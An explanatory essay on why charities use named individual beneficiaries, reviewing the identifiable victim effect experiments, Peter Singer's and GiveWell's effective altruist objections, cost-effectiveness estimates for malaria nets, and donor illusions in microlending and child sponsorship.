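# Named beneficiaries in charity appeals and the effective altruist case against them

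## Why charities build appeals around one named person

Charities that ask the public for money often show donors a named beneficiary, one person in need who is usually presented with a name, a face and a short story. Charities can also present the same kind of need in figures. Donors then learn little about the people in need, called statistical beneficiaries, beyond how many there are. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) contains one of the best-known comparisons of the two approaches.

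In one set of experiments, some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read an appeal that began, "Any money that you donate will go to Rokia." According to the text, she was desperately poor and might go hungry or starve, but a gift would change her life for the better. Save the Children would work with her family and neighbours to provide food, schooling, basic medical care and hygiene lessons. Other participants read a list of facts instead: more than three million children in Malawi were short of food; Zambia's maize harvest had fallen 42 percent since 2000, and some three million people there faced hunger; four million Angolans had fled their homes; and over 11 million Ethiopians needed immediate food aid. The researchers took the material for both texts from Save the Children's website. When each participant read only one of the two appeals, with no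 other intervention, Rokia's raised more than twice as much money.

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to a particular identified person than to people described by numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the underlying distinction in a 1968 essay on public spending that saves lives. "There is a distinction between an individual life and a statistical life," he wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of Jenni and Loewenstein's *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997). Schelling expected people to swamp the post office with small donations if they heard that a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He expected hardly anyone to donate on hearing that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would decline and slightly more patients would die. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of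 Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2014) also traces the term "value of statistical life", now routine in benefit-cost analysis, to Schelling's essay. The identifiable victim effect got its name later. Jenni and Loewenstein defined it in terms of what a society will spend to save lives, and experimenters have since studied it in terms of what one donor gives.

Charities knew the pattern before researchers did, as Deborah Small, lead author on the Rokia experiments, agreed in a Social Science Space interview, *Deborah Small on Charitable Giving* (2023). The obvious example is the poster child, a named beneficiary whose picture raises money for a general cause and not only for that person. According to Mental Floss's *Who Was the Original 'Poster Child'?*, the American charity now called Easterseals sold penny stamps with drawings of children on crutches in the 1930s. The March of Dimes, which President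 Franklin Roosevelt set up to fight polio, switched from drawings to a photograph of a real child, six-year-old Donald Anderson of Oregon. One picture showed him in a brace, leaning on a hospital bed, and another showed him walking unaided. Mental Floss dates the poster to 1947, but an encyclopedia entry, *March of Dimes*, dates it to January 1946. Anderson had already left hospital, and the donations paid for research and the care of polio patients in general.

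In child sponsorship, a donor makes regular payments linked to one child, although the charity often pools the money. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, names Save the Children among the charities that have long preferred to give a donor a single named child to support. The Rokia text also uses the language of sponsorship, in the phrase "other caring sponsors".

Effective altruism is the movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the uses of money and time that do the most good. Effective altruists, among them the philosopher Peter Singer and the charity evaluator GiveWell, object to appeals of this kind on two grounds: the appeals send money where it does less good, and they mislead donors about what a gift does. (Small is no opponent of the movement. She told her interviewer that she picks charities from effective altruists' recommendations.)

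### Four experiments with five dollars

The four 2007 studies followed much the same routine. On and around a university campus in Pennsylvania, an experimenter paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology products. Along with the money, they received an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Participants could give all, some or none of the money, and they sealed the envelope before handing it back. The donations went to the charity.

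In Study 1 (121 people), the researchers tested whether telling donors about the effect would even out their giving. Half the participants first read a short lesson on it, with the example of a toddler in a Texas well for whom the public sent over $700,000. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson closed the gap almost entirely by reducing gifts to Rokia, which fell by half. The nine-cent rise in gifts to the statistical appeal was well within chance. Across both appeals, people who read the lesson gave about a third less than those who did not.

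Small and colleagues then noticed a possible flaw. In the lesson, participants had read that people react "more" to specific individuals, and some might have taken "more" to mean "too much" and given less to please the researchers. In Study 2, all 99 participants read a lesson, but half read instead that people react less to statistics. The wording made no reliable difference, and the average gifts in the four groups all fell between $1.00 and $1.43. This is only limited evidence against the suspicion, because Study 2 had no group without a lesson, and 99 people split four ways are too few to reveal a modest effect of wording.

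Many charity letters combine one person's story with statistics. In Study 3 (159 people), Rokia's story alone raised $2.38, the statistics alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43. The combined appeal raised significantly less than Rokia's story alone, and not significantly more than the statistics alone. Slovic adds that gifts in the combined version were still earmarked for Rokia, so readers who also saw the statistics gave less to the same girl.

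Small and colleagues suggest another explanation for the results of Study 3, which is that people may hold back because five dollars seems pointless next to 11 million hungry Ethiopians. For Study 4 (165 people) they therefore kept the appeals the same and tried to change the reader's frame of mind. Half the participants first worked through sums, such as how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. The other half wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Rokia received $2.34 after the feelings questions and $1.19 after the sums, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed ($1.45 and $1.54). Sums about moving objects have nothing to do with the size of a famine, so a sense that the gift is pointless does not easily explain the fall. No group in Study 4 skipped both tasks, so either the sums lowered giving or the feelings questions raised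 it. The first seems likelier, since $2.34 is close to what Rokia received in Study 3 from people who had done neither.

### Sympathy, deliberation and what else might explain the gap

The proposed explanation for these results involves two mental processes, sympathy and deliberation, and *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* (Loewenstein and Small, 2007) sets out the theory at length. Sympathy is quick and motivates people to help, but it responds to things like nearness, novelty and vividness, which are poor guides to need. Deliberation weighs who needs help and whether a gift would do any good, but by itself it rarely gets anyone to act. A picture of one girl sets off sympathy, which leads to a gift. If something then makes the reader reason, the feeling influences the decision less. The list of food shortages sets off little sympathy, so reasoning has little to weaken, and it cannot easily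 supply the missing feeling. This would explain why gifts to Rokia fell while gifts to the statistical beneficiaries stayed the same.

Slovic describes the same effect in terms of perception. Attention and mental images produce feeling, and feeling leads people to help. People can picture one child and keep their attention on her, but they cannot do that with 11 million.

None of the authors thinks that reasoning always makes people less generous. Small and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and others, in which participants decided whether people with AIDS should get subsidised drugs. When a second task kept their minds busy, both liberals and conservatives favoured patients whom they did not blame for the infection. With time to think, the liberals helped patients equally, whether or not they blamed them.

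The evidence on feelings is much weaker than the evidence on donations. In Study 1, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, how morally responsible they felt for helping, and how appropriate a gift seemed. Those who read about Rokia did not score significantly higher than those who read statistics, and the lesson that halved gifts to her did not significantly change the ratings. Small and colleagues note that feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). They rightly call this only suggestive, since a difference that size could easily arise by chance with about thirty people per group. They also suggest that the lesson may have left the feeling intact but stopped people acting on it. That would explain why the lesson didn't change the ratings, but not why the two appeals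 left people feeling about the same while raising such different sums.

A second weakness is that the two texts differ in more than whether they name someone. Rokia's is about one child rather than millions of people, and it comes with her photograph. It also contains a promise that the gift will change her life and an account of what the charity will do for her, whereas the list of shortages has nothing about what a donation would buy. (Everyone read in the covering letter that the money would relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, although Rokia lives in Mali, which is in neither.) Donors who gave more to Rokia could have been responding to any of these differences, and Loewenstein and Small acknowledge that identification in real life nearly always comes with information about the person.

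In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) gave donors no information about the individual recipient, because they thought even a name may suggest a kind of person donors warm to. They varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen, by chance or by a charity. In a laboratory game, students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with an anonymous player who had lost one. Students who drew the other player's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12, though the number told them nothing about the person. In a second study, 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh were paid five dollars for a survey and then read a letter about four families from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses with poor families. People gave $2.93 on average if Habitat had already chosen one of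 the families, without saying which, and $2.33 if it had yet to choose.

This suggests that identification has some effect of its own, though the effect may be modest. The Habitat gap was 60 cents, right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance, while Rokia's lead over the statistics was $1.66 in Study 1 and $1.24 in Study 3. The comparison is rough because the appeals and the people differed, but the photograph, the child's age and the promise of a changed life could easily account for part of Rokia's lead.

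A rival explanation gives less of a role to sympathy. One identified person is a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group. Jenni and Loewenstein tested this idea against three others (that identified people are more vivid, that their deaths are more certain, and that donors judge their cases after disaster has struck rather than before) and found strong support only for the proportion of the group that could be saved. Slovic reports a 1997 study that asked people how many lives a medical institute must save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Small and colleagues accept that proportions contribute to the effect but doubt that they explain all of it, since a lesson about bias or doing a page of sums also reduces giving, and neither should make anyone think of a larger group. This argument is convincing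 for the sums but weaker for the lesson, which mentioned thousands of children who would die in car accidents.

### What fundraisers say for the practice

A fundraiser can use the effect without knowing which of these mechanisms causes it. In *People not numbers*, written for fellow fundraisers on the SOFII website, Hulme (2012) begins with a sparrow that was shot after it got into a Dutch domino record attempt and knocked over 23,000 tiles. A tribute site drew 24,000 hits, while species go extinct every day without similar tributes. Hulme argues that the sparrow drew this attention because it had an identity. He adds that if large numbers moved people to give, every child in the world would already have enough to eat.

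Much of Hulme's case concerns memory, which the experimenters did not test. Donors have to remember a cause before they can tell their friends about it. Hulme compares two messages. One lists a charity's founding year, the 114 countries it works in and the 545,115 children it vaccinated in the past year. In the other, the donor reads that, thanks to their gift, "Sally got the vaccination that saved her life". He expects readers to find the second obviously more memorable. He advises charities to pick one person who personifies the cause and use that person's story to show supporters what they can do.

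In a 2007 Stanford GSB article, Small similarly advised charities to use a simple emotional message, in a picture or a story, and called it a mistake to appeal to emotion and reason at once. Her advice follows directly from Study 3, but that study is limited evidence for it, since it involved only 159 people deciding what to do with five dollars they had just received. Results have been less consistent in later replications and in field experiments where charities send different letters to randomly chosen donors.

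Another argument for using a poster child is that the person pictured need not be the one who receives the money. GoHumanity, in *Science of Giving*, urges charities to choose one poster child so that the empathy people feel for her also benefits the statistical beneficiaries. On this view, a charity can use one person's story to raise money and still spend it according to need.

### The second-best argument

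Small and colleagues turn this into an economic argument near the end of their paper. Ideally, each extra dollar of aid would go wherever it does the most good, and money given in response to a moving story often does not. But if charities dropped the stories, donors might keep the money instead of sending it somewhere better. In that case, the best achievable outcome, which economists call a second-best optimum, may include some misdirected giving. In Study 1, the lesson made people give consistently but reduced the total the charity received.

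Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much more money a story raises and on cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar spent. In Study 1, the appeal about Rokia raised about 2.4 times as much as the appeal based on statistics. At that ratio, a story-led appeal does more good overall if each dollar it raises does more than about 41 percent as much good as a dollar raised with statistics. At the ratio in Study 3, the break-even point is 48 percent. An appeal that uses one child to represent a charity's general work easily meets this threshold, because the same programmes get the money whichever letter goes out. Money reserved for one person may well fall short if a dollar spent elsewhere would do ten times as much good.

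The claim that identification brings in "more aid than any other pitch" is too strong, because the study compared it with only one list of statistics and one appeal that combined the two. An experiment with a five-dollar payment also can't show whether a larger gift to one charity is new money or money that another charity would have received.

They write that the bias is "simply that people care inconsistently". Nobody knows the correct sum to give to a stranger in need, so nobody can call $2.83 too much or $1.17 too little. Donors could correct the bias by giving as much to the millions as they give to Rokia, although the participants in Study 1 gave less to Rokia instead. The researchers take no side on how much people should give, but they call it inefficient to concentrate large sums on a single person, because more people would benefit if donors spread the money out.

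## The argument that such appeals send money to the wrong place

The best-known argument that these appeals misdirect money comes from Singer, in *The Life You Can Save*, a 2009 book that he revised in 2019. In chapter 4 he asks why people who think they should give more often fail to, and the identifiable victim effect is the first of his five answers. Most of the chapter is psychology, but his discussion of the effect also contains a moral argument in four steps:

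1. "The mass" consists of individuals, and each of them has needs as pressing as those of "the one".
2. It is better to help the one and a second person than the one alone, better still to help a third as well, and so on.
3. Our feelings do not follow this reasoning. A single person in need moves us, and the knowledge that there are many more does not.
4. When the two conflict, the reasoning is right, so donors should correct for their feelings.

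Singer bases the third step on the Rokia experiments and a study of donations for medical treatment. Some participants in that study read that one child needed treatment costing $300,000, and others read that the same sum would save eight children. Those who read about the single child gave more. This result fits his argument better than the Rokia results do, because the appeal that raised less money would have saved eight times as many children.

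Singer is less exact about Rokia, writing that people who saw both her story and the statistics gave more than people who saw only the statistics. They did give more on average, but Small and colleagues found no significant difference. The error does not weaken Singer's own argument, but it could lead fundraisers to expect a charity that relies on figures to raise more by adding one person's story, which the study does not establish.

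Singer is blunter about the fourth step in his December 2013 Washington Post article, *Heartwarming causes are nice, but let's give to charity with our heads*. He calls the pull of the single case a flaw in our emotional make-up, left over from the millions of years when people could help only those in front of them. That history does not by itself show that the feeling is mistaken, since parents' love for their children has a similar history, so the argument depends on the first two steps. The essay *The Economics of Morality* reaches much the same conclusion from donors' own values. It says that nearly everyone claims to want their giving to help people effectively, but almost nobody can honestly claim to have seriously tried to check that it does.

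### A toddler, a wish and five sheep

Singer's main example is Jessica McClure, the toddler in the lesson that Small and colleagues gave their participants. In 1987, when she was 18 months old, she fell into a dry well in Midland, Texas. Rescuers took two and a half days to reach her while CNN showed the scene to millions of viewers, and donors sent so much money that she reportedly ended up with a trust fund of a million dollars. In the same two and a half days, by Singer's account of UNICEF figures, about 67,500 children died elsewhere from avoidable causes linked to poverty. (Child deaths have since fallen. At the 2017 rate, about 37,000 children under five would die in that time from all causes.)

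The rescue and the trust fund raise different issues. Singer observes that everyone involved in the rescue thought they had to save Jessica at any cost, and that societies treat trapped miners and lost sailors the same way, although spending the money on making dangerous road junctions safer would save more lives. He does not say that the rescuers should have left her in the well. The trust fund is easier to criticize because it did nothing to get her out.

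In the Washington Post article, Singer discussed the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to individual children with life-threatening illnesses. In November 2013, some 20,000 people in San Francisco helped it turn Miles Scott, a five-year-old with leukaemia, into "Batkid" for a day. Make-A-Wish put the average cost of a wish at $7,500. Singer calculated that the same sum could save at least two or three children if it bought bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. It could also pay for about 17 operations on young mothers with fistula, a childbirth injury that leaves them incontinent, or protect 100 children from going blind. He added that Miles's parents would surely have chosen a cure over a day as Batkid.

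This example combines two complaints: that donors prefer a child they can see on television to children they cannot identify, and that a wish is worth less than a life. Singer uses the identifiable victim effect to explain why people give to Make-A-Wish anyway, but the judgment that they could do better rests on the second complaint, which would be true even if every child at risk of malaria had a name and a photograph.

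*The Faces We Don't See*, a post from The Life You Can Save, the organisation Singer founded, gives a gentler example. In 1981 a taxi in Peru killed five sheep belonging to the family of nine-year-old Eduardo Ramos. National Geographic printed a photograph of him in tears, and readers sent nearly $7,000 without being asked. That is about $18,000 in today's money, enough by the post's estimate that it could save six lives through bed nets. The post does not blame the readers, whose money replaced the sheep and also paid for a village water pump and a programme for Andean schoolchildren.

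The post also argues more generally that if donors respond mainly to victims, charities that prevent harm are at a disadvantage, however much good they do. A charity that treats sick children can show donors a sick child, but the Against Malaria Foundation tries to keep children from getting malaria, so its photographs are of smiling people with nets.

### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

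Comparisons like Singer's need an estimate of what it costs to save a life. Saving a life costs more than the price of one net, because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) sets out a fuller calculation, with Uganda as the worked example.

It starts with the cost of reaching a child. Delivering a net costs $4.25. GiveWell estimates that people use 63 percent of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each one, and that 17 percent of them are under five. Dividing $4.25 by the product of those three numbers gives a cost of about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net. The rest follows from an imagined grant of $1 million:

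| Step | Estimate for Uganda | Result per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22.15 | about 45,000 children |
| Years of protection from each net | 2 | about 89,000 child-years |
| Yearly deaths from malaria and related causes without nets | 0.64% | about 570 deaths expected |
| Share of those deaths that nets avert | 51% | about 290 deaths averted, at $3,400 each |
| Adjustment for funders who would have paid for nets anyway | −32% | about 200 deaths averted, at $5,000 each |

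The last adjustment matters a great deal because a donor cannot take credit for all the lives the nets save if another funder would have bought some of them.

GiveWell then has to compare nets with programmes that do other kinds of good, such as raising incomes. Its unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and it counts preventing a young child's death from malaria as 116 units. After including deaths averted among older people, higher earnings in later life and some smaller adjustments, GiveWell estimated that nets in Uganda did 15.5 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries. As of May 2026, its threshold for funding a programme is six times the benchmark.

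GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs an average of $5,500 with nets, $4,500 with a programme that pays families to vaccinate infants, $4,000 with malaria medicine and $3,500 with vitamin A supplements. Costs also vary by place. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria kills an estimated 0.88 percent of young children each year. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

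GiveWell (2026) calls its own numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. Records of causes of death are poor in the countries with the most malaria. In the Ugandan example, changing the death rate from 0.3 to 0.9 percent changes the result from eight to 21 times the benchmark, and that range covers only the middle half of what GiveWell's staff consider plausible. The figure of 116 units is a value judgment that a donor may reject. Published estimates can also be wrong. In 2011, GiveWell checked one from a standard reference work and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell 2017).

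The case for nets rests on observed results as well as the model. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how researchers compared households that lived fairly near each other on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. They found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and the overall risk of child death.

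At $5,500 a life, the $7,500 that paid for an average wish would save about 1.4 lives if spent on nets. Singer's estimate of "at least two or three", which he called conservative, is therefore too high by GiveWell's present figures. By the same figures, the $18,000 that Eduardo's readers gave would save about three people, not six. The cost of a wish dates from 2013, and if it has risen since, the comparison shifts a little in Singer's favour. The Batkid event cost $105,000, according to an ethics case by the National High School Ethics Bowl, which is enough to save about 19 lives.

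Errors in GiveWell's estimate are unlikely to reverse the comparison with a wish. Even if nets cost three times as much per life saved as it estimates, $7,500 would still save an average of nearly half a child's life, and few people would value a day out that highly. The same error would matter much more in a choice between two health charities.

### When a story-led appeal still does more good

Singer's advice is for donors. Fernandez Lynch (2013), in *Peter Singer on BatKid*, thought him "absolutely right" and added that the argument also bears on how charities ought to ask for money. But a charity that accepts Singer's argument might still do more good by telling stories, because donors might otherwise give nothing.

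At the 48 percent break-even point from Study 3 of the Rokia experiments, someone who cares only about cost-effectiveness should want a single charity, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, to use whichever honest letter raises more.

Differences in cost-effectiveness between charities can easily outweigh the extra money a story raises. Suppose that a story raises $2.38 for wishes from people who would otherwise have given $1.14 for nets, the averages in Study 3. At $7,500 per wish granted and $5,500 per child's life saved, the story does more good only if granting a wish is worth at least 65 percent as much as saving a child's life. A story for a charity that only matches GiveWell's benchmark would have to raise about 16 times as much as a plain appeal for the Congolese nets to do as much good. The 65 percent threshold depends on the ratio of donations in one small study. If a story raised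 only 20 percent more than statistics, its charity would have to be at least 83 percent as cost-effective as the alternative.

The calculation so far has assumed that donors see one appeal and either give or keep their money. But donors hear from many charities, and some of what a story raises may come out of gifts they would have made elsewhere. If a charity does a tenth as much good per dollar as the charity that would otherwise have received the gift, every $100 it raises does as much good as $10 would have done there, so its appeal does net harm once more than $10 of that $100 is diverted. If all the money is new, the appeal does some good however inefficient the charity is. If people have a fixed budget for giving, stories only change how they divide it, and Singer's objection holds in full whenever the less effective charity has the better story. Diversion can also do good, when an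 effective charity's story draws money away from a less effective one.

Both sides tend to assume what suits them about whether such appeals bring in new donations or divert money from other charities. According to the Ethics Bowl case, readers who disagreed with Singer about Batkid argued that the event had probably brought Make-A-Wish hundreds of unexpected donations and inspired gifts to other charities. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what those donors would otherwise have done with the money. Eduardo's sheep look like a better example of new giving because nobody had asked the readers for anything, although some readers may have given less to other causes that year.

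Singer doubts that people need a story. In a test he calls unscientific, his organisation gave cash to strangers on street corners from Wall Street to Santa Monica, then told them they could keep it or donate it to the Against Malaria Foundation. It handed out $2,500, and the foundation received $2,421, which included some of the strangers' own money. In Study 1 of the Rokia experiments, people who read statistics gave away less than a quarter of their $5. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since the strangers had not earned the cash and were standing in front of the people who had just handed it to them, while the participants in Study 1 had earned their money and gave in private.

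There is better evidence that some donors respond to figures. GiveWell, which is known mainly for its estimates, raised $616 million in a year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. But those donors went looking for estimates, and the second-best argument is about people who would not.

### Whether donors may favour the person they know about

Some people reject the comparison itself. On a radio programme with Singer, a caller named Edna said she volunteered at a hospital and supported local charities because "I give where I can see the results". A commentator in Philanthropy Daily defended her, arguing that there is no one best way to give and that people like Edna often give more wisely than billionaires or Princeton professors. His example was Anna Peter, who spent $1,428 to fill a Washington theatre with soldiers on Christmas Day 1917. He was sure that the memory had later helped the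 wounded among them to heal, but he offered no evidence.

Edna's reason is sensible as long as she cannot check on distant charities. Singer answers that independent evaluators now do the checking. The Congolese grant, for instance, includes $9 million for surveys of whether nets reach households and whether people hang them properly. Edna's reason also gives little support to an appeal like Rokia's, because she knows her hospital from working there every week, while a donor who reads about Rokia knows only what the charity chose to print.

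Others argue that the donor's feelings are part of the purpose of giving. Carmichael, in *Calum Carmichael takes issue with a simplistic take of effective altruism*, quotes a critic named Goldberg, who says charity concerns "what we choose to let into our hearts" and gives meaning to the donor's life. This may be a good reason for donors to keep some money for causes they love, but it is based on what giving does for the donor, and a child who goes without a bed net has little reason to accept it.

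A personal tie would be a stronger reason to favor a particular person. Most people think they owe more to friends and family than to strangers, because of a shared history or promises. A photograph in a letter doesn't create that kind of tie, but child sponsorship might, if a donor has exchanged letters with the same child for years and the child has come to rely on the money.

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a defence of giving to a named person that doesn't depend on a personal tie. Under the theory, a principle is acceptable only if no one affected could reasonably reject it, and contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. On one version of the theory, the strength of a complaint depends on a person's prospects when the choice is made. By GiveWell's figures for Uganda, a net lowers a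 child's risk of death by about 1 in 150 over the two years it lasts. A child who will certainly die without an operation therefore has a much stronger complaint than any one child who might get a net, even if the nets would save more lives for the same money.

This is a problem for Singer's first step. Each of the millions of hungry people in the statistics that Small and colleagues used may well have had needs as pressing as Rokia's, but most of the children who might get nets would live without them. Singer could reply that some of them will die, and that a child who dies of malaria loses as much as a child whose name was in the newspaper. That reply seems right, at least when the numbers are large, since it is hard to see why more children should die because nobody can tell in advance which ones they will be. In any case, the contractualist defence applies to children in mortal danger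 whom a gift would save, and gives much weaker support to funding a child's day as Batkid.

### The child in the pond

Singer's own book opens with a single vivid victim. He asks readers to imagine passing a shallow pond on the way to work and seeing a toddler flailing about, unable to stay upright. Nearly everyone agrees they would have to wade in, and he argues from there to a duty to help children in poor countries. In the preface he tells the story of Wesley Autry, who jumped onto subway tracks to save a stranger, and invites readers to think of someone they love dying of malaria. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, praised the book's case as "logical and factual, but also emotional".

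Singer can easily answer the charge of hypocrisy. The child in the pond is imaginary, so no money goes to her, and readers moved by her can give to the most cost-effective charities he knows of. He uses her much as a charity uses a poster child, and the break-even calculation supports that use.

A harder objection is that Singer's pond example may be persuasive because of the same bias he warns against. If people feel too strongly about single victims, they may also overestimate what they owe the toddler, and then the example is poor evidence of what they owe everyone else. Participants in Study 1 reacted in roughly this way when they gave less to Rokia after learning about the bias. Singer needs people to correct in the other direction, by treating many victims as they already treat a single one.

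The pond example gives him some grounds for asking this. People who learn about the identifiable victim effect may decide that they were too generous to Rokia, but it is hard to imagine them deciding that they may walk past a drowning toddler. Their judgment that they must save the toddler seems to survive reflection in a way that their judgment about how much to give does not. But it does not settle how much a person should give when there are millions of such children, because the toddler needs rescuing only once.

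## The argument that such appeals mislead donors, and charities' answers

Unlike readers of Singer's pond example, donors who choose a real person on a charity's website often expect their money to reach that person, and they are often wrong. GiveWell calls this a donor illusion, the false impression that a gift pays for one specific person or item. In *Donor illusions* (2009), GiveWell argued that donors love to say their gift helped a particular person, but international charities can rarely arrange their work to make this true, so they imply a closer link than exists.

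GiveWell also criticizes how charities choose the people they show. A charity can accurately describe what it did for one woman and spend the money as donors expect, but still mislead them if most of its clients gained far less than she did.

### Loans, sponsored children and cows

Kiva is a website where members of the public lend $25 or more, without interest, to borrowers whose photographs and stories appear on the site. In the Center for Global Development's *Kiva Is Not Quite What It Seems* (2009), David Roodman described Phong Mut, a Cambodian borrower who needed $800. When he wrote, Kiva's users had put up only $25, but a local lender, MAXIMA, had already lent her the full amount on 8 September. MAXIMA listed her on Kiva 13 days later and would lend someone else whatever Kiva sent. Roodman found that, of all that month's loans, local lenders had paid out only 4.3 percent after Kiva's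 users had fully funded them.

Kiva's users were also mistaken about their risk, which depended more on the local lender than on the borrower they chose. If a borrower defaulted, the lender often covered the loss to protect its reputation on the site. Another analyst, Daniel Rozas, calculated that the failure of three local lenders had caused 93 percent of all defaults on Kiva.

Roodman thought Kiva was right to work this way, because making Phong Mut wait a month while Americans decided whether she deserved a loan would have been wasteful and demeaning. But he objected to how Kiva described the process, and Kiva changed its site. He later praised the new loan pages for describing the process clearly.

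Kiva's current explanations are less consistent. Kiva tells lenders that a local partner pays out the loan and then uploads it, but the same page promises that "your funds are allocated to the borrower". In an FAQ, Kiva (2022) says instead that the partner hands over the money after users have funded the loan. That order is correct for loans Kiva makes directly, such as those in the United States, which it pays out only once users have funded them in full.

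GiveWell's second example was child sponsorship at Save the Children, which by 2009 disclosed that it pooled sponsors' payments to fund programmes for all eligible children in an area. Sponsorship charities had been under pressure to explain themselves since 1998, when the Chicago Tribune published an investigation that Roodman recounts. The newspaper's staff sponsored a dozen children and then went to find them. Several had received few or none of the promised benefits. A 12-year-old girl in Mali had died soon after her sponsorship began, and Save the Children had kept accepting money for her for nearly two years. The charity then found at least two dozen other sponsors who had paid for dead children in Mali, two of them for as long as five years. Pooling does not excuse this, but it helps explain how it could happen, because the programmes that sponsors funded could continue unchanged after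 a sponsored child died.

Save the Children in the United States has stopped offering donors individual children to sponsor, after a review it began in 2020. The charity explains in *Child Sponsorship* that letters and gifts for some children disappointed others, that the scheme adapted poorly when conflict or extreme weather displaced families, and that the change will reduce administrative costs. It still pools the money, "just like before". The charity could therefore drop the link to one child and keep the programmes, much as GiveWell's criticism implied.

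Other charities are divided over child sponsorship. Right to Childhood, formerly SOS Children's Villages UK, has ended sponsorships, according to Civil Society's *Children's charity changes name after exit from global federation* (2026). ActionAid has said it will rethink schemes it has run since 1972, according to World Evangelical Alliance's *As Christian organizations mull model, impact of child sponsorship*, but it has continued to offer British sponsors a "special relationship" with a child. ChildFund states openly in *how does sponsorship work* that it pools donations.

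The third example was Heifer International, whose gift catalogue lets donors pay for a cow or a flock of chicks for a poor family. GiveWell pointed to the fine print, and Heifer still uses almost the same words: each donation "represents a contribution to its entire mission". Heifer does keep separate accounts for each kind of animal, according to its *About Animals*, and moves money between them when one runs out. But Kelly MacNeil, a communications specialist at Heifer, told the magazine GOOD that money for chicks might pay for seeds, tree planting or the charity's management, because communities decide what would be useful.

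### Whether the illusion matters

James Dillard, a reader of GiveWell's blog, replied that none of this was an illusion. He argued that people who order a book from Amazon don't expect the exact copy pictured, and that donors should likewise care about results rather than the route their money takes. Holden Karnofsky answered that donors, unlike Amazon's customers, generally don't understand the arrangement. He asked why donors who did understand it would lend through Kiva when they could make a larger gift to one of its partners, since it would be tax-deductible. He also asked why sponsorship charities had sent thank-you notes, some of them faked, signed by particular children.

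The thank-you notes are better evidence than the argument about tax. Nobody needs to fake a note for donors who know that their money is pooled, whereas the tax argument compares donors with Kiva's lenders, who usually get their money back. Karnofsky had no survey of what donors believed, and Roodman only suspected that most of Kiva's users were unaware. *Child Sponsorship*, by the charity monitor BBB Wise Giving Alliance, gives them some support by describing pooling as a "commonly misunderstood aspect" of sponsorship.

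Dillard then proposed that charities divide their total costs by the number of children they help and advertise that figure. Karnofsky said he would gladly judge charities by results alone, but that it was often impossible even to begin doing so. Donor illusions exaggerate what a gift achieves by focusing on "your money" and the best case. GiveWell made a similar complaint about Smile Train, which pays for cleft surgery and had published charts suggesting that every $250 donated provided an operation. Smile Train removed the charts but kept making the claim.

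Jeanne Panossian, who ran a very small charity, defended the practice. She wrote that donors demand a personal link and usually decide within 15 to 30 seconds. Many had interrupted her to ask whether they could just sponsor a family or a member of the armed forces, and she had stopped explaining how her organisation worked unless someone asked. She wrote, "I hate doing this," but argued that the people she helped were worth the extra money.

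This is the second-best argument applied to honesty, and it depends on how much money charities would lose by being honest. Roodman's evidence was MicroPlace, a competitor of Kiva's that invited users to invest in "the organization that helped Filadelfo Sotelo" rather than in Sotelo himself. MicroPlace lagged far behind Kiva, and Roodman thought its honesty was probably one reason. Kiva's own experience is more encouraging. Its first partner in Uganda had invented many of his borrowers, and when Kiva told its users, most thanked it and lent their refunds again, according to its co-founder Matt Flannery. But Kiva had told them about a fraud, not that the personal link was partly fictional in ordinary cases too. Kiva has now funded over $2 billion in loans, so the clearer loan pages evidently did not ruin it, though nobody knows how much it would have raised without them.

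Even if candour does cost money, Panossian's argument leaves out how misleading appeals affect donors' ability to choose well. A donor who thinks $25 gets one woman a loan cannot sensibly compare Kiva with a charity that describes its work accurately. Roodman also asked whether anyone should trust a charity's claims about its results if it obscures how it operates.

GiveWell makes a bold claim of its own when it tells donors that they can save a life, but alongside the claim it explained that the life saved is an average over many gifts. In a post at the end of 2009, it warned donors that a gift to its top charities "can't literally be linked to an individual". The money might sit in reserves, and $1,000 alone might change nothing, although 50 or 100 such gifts could pay for many more people to get treatment.

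### How charities choose their stories

Suppose a charity works with 10,000 people and one in a hundred does spectacularly well. The charity then has 100 true success stories, enough to publish one a week for almost two years, but donors learn nothing from them about the other 9,900 people. In GiveWell's *Qualitative evidence vs. stories* (2009), Karnofsky complained that charities share a few stories without explaining how they chose them, and he inferred that they choose the most favourable. But he would find a booklet of unedited answers from 100 clients extremely valuable if the charity selected the clients in a reasonable and open way and asked them all the same open-ended questions.

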